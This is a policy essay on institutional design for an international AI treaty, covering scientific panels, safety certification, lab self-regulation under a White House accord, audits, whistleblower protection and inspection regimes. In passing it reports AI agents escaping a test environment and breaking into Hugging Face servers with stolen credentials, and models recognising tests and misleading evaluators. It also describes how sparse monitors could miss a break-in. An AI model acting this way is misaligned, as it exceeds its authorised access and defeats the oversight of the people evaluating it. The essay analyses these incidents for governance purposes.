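The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and say that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the Assembly asked the panel to document disagreement as well as agreement. A general disclaimer doesn't show whether one member doubted a finding or fifteen did, so a government that dislikes the finding can claim that many did. The panel could publish the number of members who dissent from each main conclusion and let them explain why in a signed note. Because signing can expose members to pressure from their home country, they should also be able to dissent anonymously.

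The Assembly also left the panel to write its own procedures. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish those rules. The rules matter because a co-chair who can decide what counts as consensus has some control over the panel's conclusions.

Governments cannot edit the panel's reports, but they can end the panel. The Assembly may decide whether to continue it at a review in the session that begins in September 2027. A panel that expects to publish unwelcome findings would be safer with a fixed life of about ten years and members who serve one long, non-renewable term.

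### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to the report, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Governments can therefore have their comments heard without being able to veto any of the text, and the experts can publish every year.

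This arrangement relies heavily on the chair, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. The UN panel's report cites the Safety Report several times, including for its point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. This overlap is no reason to doubt the findings, but it means a government should not count the two reports as independent opinions when they agree. A treaty that relied on several scientific bodies to check one another would have to bar anyone from leading more than one.

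Both groups also work mainly from other people's evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that relying on peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which laboratories hold privately. Tucker and colleagues add that the UN panel criticised developers for assessing themselves, then relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. A treaty could require each party to make its laboratories answer the panel's requests for data, and let the panel publish any refusal. If the panel certifies, missing data should count against the laboratory, because otherwise the laboratory would gain by withholding its worst results.

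### Who could certify a scientific consensus on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher and colleagues quote this condition at the start of their treaty proposal. The statement is about thirty words long and does not specify who would judge when scientists have reached that consensus.

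Scientists do not yet agree, under any reasonable test, that advanced AI is safe. When the UN panel's report came out, Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task.

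A harder case would arise if the estimates fell and every qualified scientist put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. They would agree on the risk, but "safely" also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and scientists have no special authority over that. So the parties should set the acceptable level of risk in the treaty, before any laboratory asks for a certificate, and the scientists should judge only whether the evidence shows that the risk is within that limit.

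Good test results would not be enough. The UN panel warned that models may recognise when they are being tested and can mislead their evaluators. Evidence from weaker models may also not apply to stronger ones. A panel could reasonably ask for an explanation of why the system is controllable, which independent teams have tried and failed to refute. It could also limit each certificate to one training run of a stated size. This would be slow and might keep a safe system out of use for years, but the delay is probably worth accepting because approving an unsafe system may be irreversible.

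No existing body could do this job well. The UN panel has no authority over civilian training runs and cannot look at military ones. The experts behind the Safety Report have no legal powers, and the staff of national AI safety institutes work for governments, some of which host the laboratories. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could lift the ban by amending the text, whatever scientists thought. A treaty would need its own certifying panel, and the states and companies waiting for a certificate should not be able to appoint most of its members.

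The shortage of independent experts would remain. According to the UN panel, companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Many of the people who best understand frontier systems work for these companies, and many of the others need a company's permission to study those systems. An academic whose research depends on access to a company's model has a reason not to vote against that company.

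A 24-member panel might need an 80% majority, or 20 votes, to certify a system as safe. If 16 members have ties to laboratories and all vote yes, only four of the other eight have to join them. The panel could then announce a broad consensus even though half of its independent members thought the system unsafe. A double majority, such as also requiring six of the eight independent votes, would prevent this. But three independent members could then block a certificate, so laboratories and governments would fight over who counted as independent.

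Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would leave a panel that knew too little. The treaty could instead pay for independent scientists to work on frontier models for several years before any vote, under access rights that no company could withdraw. Company experts could still give evidence and answer questions without voting on the certificate.

The drafters also have to say whether a certificate ends the ban or only allows the parties to end it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990 on the best scientific advice. Its scientists worked out a method for setting safe catch limits, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned. The commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to allow commercial catches. Many members opposed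 whaling for reasons unrelated to the number of whales. Even if scientists considered superintelligence controllable, governments might likewise oppose it because of its effects on jobs or the balance of power. If they want to be able to keep the ban for such reasons, the treaty should require a separate vote to end it after the certificate is issued, so that they don't have to dispute the science.

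## Using the laboratories' knowledge without giving them the decision

Anyone who certifies a model or checks compliance with a training limit has to get most of the facts from the laboratory concerned, which stands to lose a lot of money if the finding goes against it. A treaty therefore has to draw on the laboratories' knowledge without letting them use it to control the result.

### Roles for a laboratory

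A laboratory has the least formal power if it only answers questions and hands over test results, without taking part in meetings. An observer can also attend meetings and usually speak, so it learns early what governments are planning. A member of a technical committee helps write the estimates that governments rely on, such as how reliable a test is or how long a safeguard would take to build. A voting member votes on the decision itself. A self-regulator writes its own rules and checks its own compliance.

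A treaty can give a laboratory different roles depending on the matter. The laboratory's engineers might sit on a committee that compares testing methods, but only answer questions when the council considers one of their own training runs.

The best argument for giving companies a formal role is that they will try to influence the treaty anyway, and Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that including them would replace private lobbying with an open and accountable process. Her proposed treaty organisation would include governments, large AI companies, research institutes and civil society groups, and governments could veto its basic standards. She also expects companies to agree more easily than hostile governments do, as they have at the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards.

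The best argument against giving laboratories a vote in the assembly is that they could still privately lobby the ministers who vote alongside them. Bayer herself writes that the lobbying power of large technology companies amounts to regulatory capture, and Chesterman observes that these companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. Votes for companies would also count some interests twice, because a government that wants its laboratories to stay ahead already considers their interests when it votes.

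Bayer's argument is a good reason to let companies speak on the record but a weak reason to let them vote. A treaty could provide most of the openness she wants by making companies' submissions public and requiring delegates to disclose their meetings with companies.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives laboratories the strongest role by letting them regulate themselves. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

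The accord followed several incidents in which models entered computer systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases reported by Anthropic, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, sets out four layers of checks. Each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these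 people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". An administration can still hurt a laboratory in other ways, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

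It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the dates that the White House announced:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
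| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit, and its board committee could review compliance before the auditor reports anything.

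The accord does have some advantages over a treaty. Six rivals agreed to it without years of negotiation, and it covers training as well as release. *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, described it as a start. The accord mentions possible future laws, and the task force may recommend some. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force had 120 days from mid-October to study how the government should handle AI, and it commissioned a report on risks that include model control and accountability.

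### Who controls each check

How independent these checks are depends largely on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people who do them. Where the accord does not cover this, the table is based on the assumption that companies follow their ordinary practice.

| Check | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Management | The company | Management | Board committee |
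| Internal team | Management | The company | Management | Board committee |
| Outside auditor | The company | The company | The company | Board committee |
| Board committee | The board | The company | The board, or shareholders who replace its members | No outside body |

The engineers who run the internal controls know the model best, and it makes sense for them to work for the laboratory as long as someone independent checks their work. The internal team cannot do that check itself, because its members answer to the laboratory's executives. Basu mentions that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff had recognised the danger but could not make the executives act on it.

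The outside auditor has a different employer but depends on the laboratory for the contract. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose future contracts with that laboratory and perhaps with others. The accord also limits the auditor to checking whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the laboratory decides what is intended. Suppose a laboratory designs a monitor that reviews one in every hundred tasks its AI agents carry out. An auditor could confirm that the monitor reviews exactly that share, and the laboratory would pass even if the unreviewed tasks included a break-in.

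The board committee can be the most independent check, but its independence varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace any director. Anthropic set up a trust to elect a majority of its directors, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Both companies could have a committee that meets the accord's description, but Meta's would depend much more on one person.

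None of the four layers sends findings to a government or another outside body. The parties to a treaty that relied on the accord would therefore learn about a failure only if the company or one of its employees chose to report it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Reporting a failure can be risky for employees, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a justified dismissal from retaliation. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. These events are the background to the dispute described in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

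On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the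 dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three shared, and a laboratory has good reasons to protect some information even from an evaluator, such as customers' data or an unfixed security flaw. The dismissals came after METR's report was published, so they did not stop it. But even on OpenAI's account, the company under investigation set the rules for what its staff could tell the investigator, decided whether they had broken those rules and chose the punishment.

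According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers addressed their letter to three OpenAI bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. A treaty body could have examined the shared material in confidence and reached its own view.

Existing law protects only some warnings from laboratory staff. A 2025 law in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, protects safety staff at frontier laboratories who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the permitted recipients, although they may understand a technical warning better than an attorney general would.

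### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization, which has set standards for working conditions since 1919, gives private groups a vote. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, so an employer delegate can vote against their own government. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

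Employers have only a quarter of the votes, and workers, whose interests often conflict with theirs, have another quarter. Governments must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations of each. If a government names only one of the two, that delegate can speak but not vote, so the government cannot gain an allied vote by leaving the other out. Even if employers won a vote, the resulting convention would bind only the states that ratified it.

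Employers have still been able to block decisions. A conference vote is valid only if enough delegates vote for or against, not counting abstentions. In 2005 a convention on work in the fishing industry received 288 votes to 8 but failed because the employers' group abstained, leaving the total one short of the 297 needed. The conference adopted a convention on the subject two years later. In 2012 employers objected to how the ILO's legal experts interpreted the right to strike. They and the workers could not agree which countries' cases to examine, so the conference committee that questions governments about breaches examined none that year.

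An AI treaty with 40 parties could copy this formula, with a public representative in place of the worker. It would have 160 delegates, of whom 40 would represent companies. If all 160 voted, a proposal would need 107 votes to pass and 54 could block it, so the companies would need only 14 allies to block a proposal. If only five of the parties had frontier laboratories, the other 35 company delegates might represent businesses that use AI, whose interests could differ from the laboratories'. But many of these businesses would rent their models from the same few laboratories, and might not want to annoy them.

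It is also unclear who could fill the unions' role. Unions have members, money and officials, and can call a strike if employers ignore them. The people an unsafe model might harm have no comparable organisation. Without a strong opposing group, the main effect of the ILO formula would be to give laboratories a quarter of the votes.

### Industry experts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gives companies less formal power but makes more use of what they know. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has committees on refrigeration, foams, fire suppression and other uses of ozone-damaging chemicals. Engineers from industry sit on them with government and university experts. The committees report on which substitutes work, what they cost and how soon they could be available, and the parties then decide whether to tighten the limits.

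Several rules limit the companies' influence. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and must disclose their interests. Governments nominate the members, and the parties appoint the committee chairs. Reports must include minority views, so a company's expert who disagrees with a finding can record that disagreement without being able to remove the finding.

The variety of companies probably mattered more. Manufacturers of the old chemicals had a reason to exaggerate how hard the chemicals would be to replace, but the companies that bought them often wanted a substitute, and other manufacturers hoped to sell one. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. The company had stopped using it by early 1992, about four years before rich countries had to. After that, it was much harder to claim that electronics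 companies needed CFC-113.

The results were weaker where users wanted to keep the chemical. Rich countries were meant to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005. A technical committee reviewed requests for exemptions, but the parties allowed some American strawberry growers to use it for another decade. The parties made the final decisions, so confining companies to an advisory committee does not help much if their governments argue for them in the assembly.

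Fewer companies build frontier AI than the ozone committees could consult, and outsiders cannot easily test the AI companies' claims. If a laboratory says that a safeguard would take two years to build, only a handful of other laboratories can tell whether this is true, and they may want the same delay. Cloud companies and large customers know a good deal about AI, but some of them have a stake in the laboratories. Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

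Rivalry between the laboratories helps to some extent, because a laboratory that obeys a training limit wants to know if another is breaking it. But laboratories are more likely to expose each other's violations than to argue for a limit that would slow all of them. A technical committee for AI would therefore need the same kind of independent experts as a certifying panel, so that someone without a stake could repeat the laboratories' tests.

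### Clauses for a drafter

A treaty binds states, so each party would have to put rules for laboratories into its national law. Bayer suggests that companies also sign contracts with her treaty organisation covering the interfaces that connect advanced models to networks and other software. Companies that broke the terms could lose their access keys. She compares this to ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names and gets its power from private contracts. The contracts could help control how companies use models, but a laboratory could still train a model without connecting it to anything, so training limits would need national law.

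The first clause would take the choice of auditor away from the laboratory:

> The secretariat shall assign each laboratory an auditor for three years, chosen by lot from a list the assembly has approved. A laboratory may object to an auditor only for a conflict of interest and may not end the appointment.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this approach. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59%. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator, in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate reports. The randomly assigned auditors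 were 80% less likely than the usual auditors to pass a factory that was over the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not work as well without the repeated measurements. Repeating a smoke measurement is also easier than repeating an evaluation of an AI model, and few organisations can evaluate frontier models. An AI treaty might have to train more auditors before assigning them at random made much difference.

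The money for the audits could come from a common pool:

> Each laboratory shall pay into a common audit fund in proportion to the computing power it owns or rents. The fund shall pay auditors at fixed rates, whatever they find.

A laboratory could no longer reward a lenient auditor or cut a strict one's funding. Charging for computing power is safer than charging for each training run, because auditors who relied on fees for each run would have a reason to approve more of them.

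Auditors might still hope for a job at the laboratory they are checking, which would probably pay far more. An American law passed after the Enron accounting scandal bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if someone from its audit team becomes one of that company's top finance officers. An AI treaty could restrict movement in both directions:

> No auditor or treaty official may work for a laboratory within one year of taking part in a decision about it. No one may take part in a decision about a laboratory that employed them in the previous two years, or in which they hold shares or options.

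Waiting periods would put off some of the few people who understand frontier models. The treaty body could reduce the problem by paying its former staff while they wait, and by letting recent laboratory employees work on matters that do not affect their old employer.

Staff also need a protected way to report problems:

> Laboratory staff may give the assigned auditor or the secretariat any information relevant to compliance, despite any confidentiality agreement. If a laboratory dismisses someone within two years of such a report, it must prove to an independent reviewer that it had another reason.

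Under this clause, OpenAI could still dismiss someone for leaking material to the public or a competitor. But if it dismissed someone who had reported to an assigned auditor, the reviewer could examine what that person had shared and ask the company to prove its case. Some employees might report mainly to protect themselves from a dismissal they expected for other reasons, so the reviewer would need to be able to reject those claims. The auditor and secretariat would also need strong security because they would be attractive targets for spies.

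A last clause deals with the technical committees:

> Laboratory employees may hold no more than a quarter of the seats on a technical committee. When the committee considers a particular laboratory, employees of that laboratory, of its investors and of competing laboratories shall answer questions and then withdraw.

When a committee decides whether a laboratory has passed its tests, that laboratory's employees have to withdraw, and so do its competitors' employees, because their companies could gain from an unfavourable decision. If no one else had to withdraw, a committee of 20 with at most five laboratory employees would keep at least 15 members, whereas one with 12 would keep only eight. The laboratories' experts could still help design the tests and explain the results.

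## Separating inspectors from those who act on their findings

Auditors and technical committees can examine only the training runs they know about. A government or laboratory that plans to break the treaty will hide its runs, so the treaty also needs inspectors who can visit suspected sites. Inspectors see valuable secrets, and their reports can lead to sanctions or a military attack. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests therefore have inspectors gather the facts, while other bodies decide what the facts mean and how to respond.

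### One suspected training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 calculations. Country D has a satellite image of a warehouse in Country C that gives off as much heat as a data centre but is not on the treaty's chip register. D asks for an explanation, and C replies that a film studio uses the building to render special effects. D doesn't believe this and requests a challenge inspection. The inspectors find 10,000 AI chips with a three-week gap in their usage records. If each chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second, the chips could have done about 1.8 × 10^25 in that time, 18 times the limit.

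This does not yet show that C broke the treaty, because the chips may have been running an old model for customers, which the treaty allows. Somebody has to decide whether the gap in the records is proof enough, which is a legal judgement. If C did break the treaty, somebody also has to decide whether to warn it, cut off its chip supply or do something harsher. That is a political decision, because a penalty usually does some harm to the governments that impose it.

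An agency that both inspected countries and acted on the findings would find it hard to report honestly. Inspectors who knew that their finding would trigger sanctions might leave out a detail to avoid a crisis, or overstate weak evidence because they wanted a country punished. The country would also have more reason to keep them out. If the member states did both jobs themselves, each state could vote for whichever facts suited it.

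Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, inspectors report what they found and how far the inspected state cooperated. Every party receives the report, so nobody can suppress it. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, then considers whether a violation occurred and can recommend measures to the conference of all parties. The nuclear test-ban treaty restricts its staff more tightly, since its secretariat may not state any conclusion about whether a party has complied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty's verification rules.

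During the war in Syria, chemical weapons inspectors were at first allowed to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint team with the UN could name those responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let their own secretariat identify perpetrators. The secretariat later blamed the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights. An AI treaty should let inspectors say who ran the chips, since that is a question of fact, and leave the penalty to others.

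Separating inspection from enforcement slows the response. Country C's 10,000 chips could pass the limit in about 28 hours, long before any council had ruled. The treaty therefore has to allow a short pause on suspicion alone.

### Two ways to authorise an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The council may stop only a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and doing so takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

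The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) would allow an inspection only if at least 30 of its council's 51 members voted for it within 96 hours. The accuser and the accused could speak but not vote. An earlier draft required only a simple majority of 26, but negotiators raised the number to satisfy China. The treaty is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

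Suppose the accuser and the accused both sit on the council. Under the chemical weapons rule, 39 members can vote, and 31 of them must vote against an inspection to stop it, so it goes ahead if nine refuse. Under the test-ban rule, 49 can vote, and an inspection is blocked if 20 of them do not vote yes. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no, so those 20 can protect an ally without having to defend it in public.

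A powerful state may not find it hard to get 20 votes. The treaty text published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, gives ten council seats to North America and Western Europe. If the United States were accused and held one of those seats, it would need the votes of the other nine members from its region and 11 from elsewhere.

The table adds the two AI drafts, the MIRI draft and its companion on the If Anyone Builds It website.

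| | Chemical weapons | Test ban | MIRI draft | Companion draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 | 2 | 15 |
| Votes required | 31 to stop | 30 to approve | 2 to approve | 8 to approve |
| Can an accused member vote? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other members needed to shield an accused member | 31, voting against | 20, not voting yes | None | 7, not voting yes |

The argument for requiring approval is that states can misuse inspections. A rival could demand entry to a data centre to learn how many chips a laboratory has and how it connects them, so states might be readier to join a treaty if a council had to approve each visit. But the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty also have other protections, and both let a state cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. If a state requests an abusive inspection, the council can consider making it pay for the inspection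 under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and could suspend its right to request another under the test-ban treaty.

Making inspections easy to authorise may achieve less than expected, because states may be reluctant to request them. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may provoke retaliation or look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could have the secretariat choose some sites at random, so that those inspections would not imply an accusation.

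Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors on site send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to end it. But they may drill into the ground only if a majority approves. This is a useful compromise that an AI treaty could adapt. A first visit to count chips, read power meters and seal the records could go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected, but opening the records or examining a model's weights would need a majority vote.

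Inspectors would have to arrive much sooner than they do for nuclear tests. Test-ban inspectors may take six days to arrive, but an underground explosion leaves traces for weeks. In six days, 10,000 chips could do about 5 × 10^24 calculations, and the weights of a very large model fit on a portable drive. The drafts from Scher and colleagues and from *If Anyone Builds It* both require access within 24 hours and let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. These searches would not stop someone from sending the weights out over a cable.

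### Inspections and approvals in the MIRI draft

Article X of the MIRI draft lets any party request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and no clause removes an accused member's vote. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or an ally's.

An inspected state can also obstruct an inspection by refusing to approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to agree on lists of acceptable inspectors with the parties, but this would help only if a state could not withdraw its approval once it knew a team was coming. The MIRI draft needs the rule used in the chemical weapons treaty, which lets a state reject inspectors in advance but not after it has been notified of an inspection.

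Scher and colleagues expect the two founders to watch each other mainly through their own intelligence services. This could work well for large data centres, which are hard to hide. But if American intelligence suspected a smaller site in China, the United States could not send anyone to check it without China's consent.

The MIRI draft could solve part of this problem without adding a third council member by giving each founder a yearly quota of inspections that need no vote. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set such a quota. Each side could at first carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year on the other's territory, the same number as the MIRI draft's yearly cap on challenge inspections in any one country. But the missile inspectors could visit only listed sites. If the quota covered any suspected site, both founders would have to accept broader inspections than the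 1987 treaty allowed.

The MIRI draft also has inspectors decide who may train a model. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site. Either can refuse or demand changes. The lower limit is low enough that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in around a week, according to Scher and colleagues.

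Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a model of that size. The American inspector approves it, but the Chinese inspector keeps asking for changes. The draft gives inspectors no deadline, and Brazil can complain only to the council on which the same two governments sit. An American laboratory in the same position would have better prospects because the United States, unlike Brazil, could hold up Chinese training runs in return.

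Requiring both approvals would prevent either founder from secretly favouring its own laboratories, and would let each see the other's training code before a run began. But the inspectors act as investigator, judge and licensing office at once, on behalf of governments with laboratories of their own. They could instead check the code and report to the technical body, which would decide whether to approve the run.

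In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency decides whether to approve a training run, and if it does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. It can extend the period as often as it likes, though a party can appeal against excessive delay. Treating silence as approval is risky, because a laboratory could get a dangerous run approved by applying when the staff are overworked. It would be safer to require written reasons for a refusal and send any late application to a second team.

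### How US intelligence used UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts and usually kept paying them. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane with American pilots. UNSCOM could hardly refuse this help, because Iraq was hiding its programmes and only a few governments had people who knew how to find them.

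From 1996 UNSCOM also used equipment and analysts from friendly governments to intercept the communications of the Iraqi units that it believed were moving the weapons. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone planning to attack him. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had built hidden listening equipment into UNSCOM's remote camera system and used it to spy on the Iraqi military for three years without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

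UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998, when its chairman reported that Iraq was not cooperating and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for using force against a state that defies inspectors. The bombing may also make states fear that letting inspectors in could lead to an attack. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it never allowed UNSCOM to return.

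The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. UNMOVIC recruited inspectors from many countries, trained them itself, and employed them as UN staff on UN salaries. Its money came from a fixed share of Iraq's oil sales, which the UN controlled, so it did not depend on donations from governments. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted tips from intelligence services but would not give them information in return.

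These changes had a drawback, since some of the most experienced inspectors had come from the governments that UNMOVIC now kept at a distance. UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but the United States and Britain relied on their own intelligence, which turned out to be wrong, and invaded anyway. UNMOVIC's independent findings did give other Security Council members a good reason to withhold their approval.

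An AI treaty would face a similar shortage of experts, many of whom work for laboratories or intelligence services. The test-ban treaty forbids inspectors to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. An AI treaty should include the same rule, but inspectors would find it easier to obey if the treaty body paid them and their old employer could not decide their next promotion. The inspectors in the MIRI draft would openly represent the United States and China. This openness would avoid the kind of deception UNSCOM's leaders experienced, but every other party would have officials from two rival powers in its data centres.

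### Standards supplied by one agency

A government can also get secrets by supplying technology that others use. Encryption needs numbers that outsiders cannot guess. In 2006 the American standards institute, NIST, published a standard with several methods for generating them. One of these, Dual_EC, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.

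Dual_EC relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Whoever chose them could have set P = dQ for a secret number d. Anyone who knew d could use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to work out its internal state and predict the numbers that followed, which is not feasible without d. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007, but the standard stayed in use. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST dropped the method the next year.

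Nobody outside the agency has publicly proved that it knew d, but other people could exploit the same design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own value of Q, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that value, apparently to read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not discover this until 2015.

The NSA also supplied the "seeds" for several elliptic curves in an American standard adopted in 2000. A public formula turns each seed into a curve, so anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but not how the NSA had picked the seed. It might have tried millions of seeds to find a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. People searching for the seeds' origin had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, announced that one of the company's models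 had instead traced them to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he had reproduced the result. According to Anthropic, the finding makes a hidden weakness much less plausible.

For years, outsiders could not settle whether either set of numbers was safe. Because the NSA did not explain the seeds, a probably harmless standard remained under suspicion for a quarter of a century. A treaty body should therefore publish how it chose every fixed number in its equipment, and rival states can choose the numbers together. Each state picks a random number and publishes a scrambled version that commits it to that choice. Once all have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them. No state can steer the result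 if at least one of the others chose honestly. A state that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number and force a repeat, but everyone would see the refusal.

### Monitoring equipment built by one state

An AI treaty might depend on power meters, cameras and chips that report how much computation they have done. American companies design most AI chips, so other states would worry about what else the equipment reported. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote tracking and shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips had such back doors. After UNSCOM's cameras, a rival government will probably want more than the supplier's denial.

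The inspected state can protect itself against tampered devices by choosing at random which one to install. Suppose the United States supplies ten identical meters for a Chinese data centre. China picks one to install and takes the other nine apart. If one meter contains a hidden transmitter, there is a 90% chance that China finds it. If two do, China is certain to take at least one of them apart. This works only for tampering that an engineer can see. Taking apart a device that used the random number generator Dual_EC would have revealed its constants P and Q, but not whether somebody knew d, the secret number that relates them.

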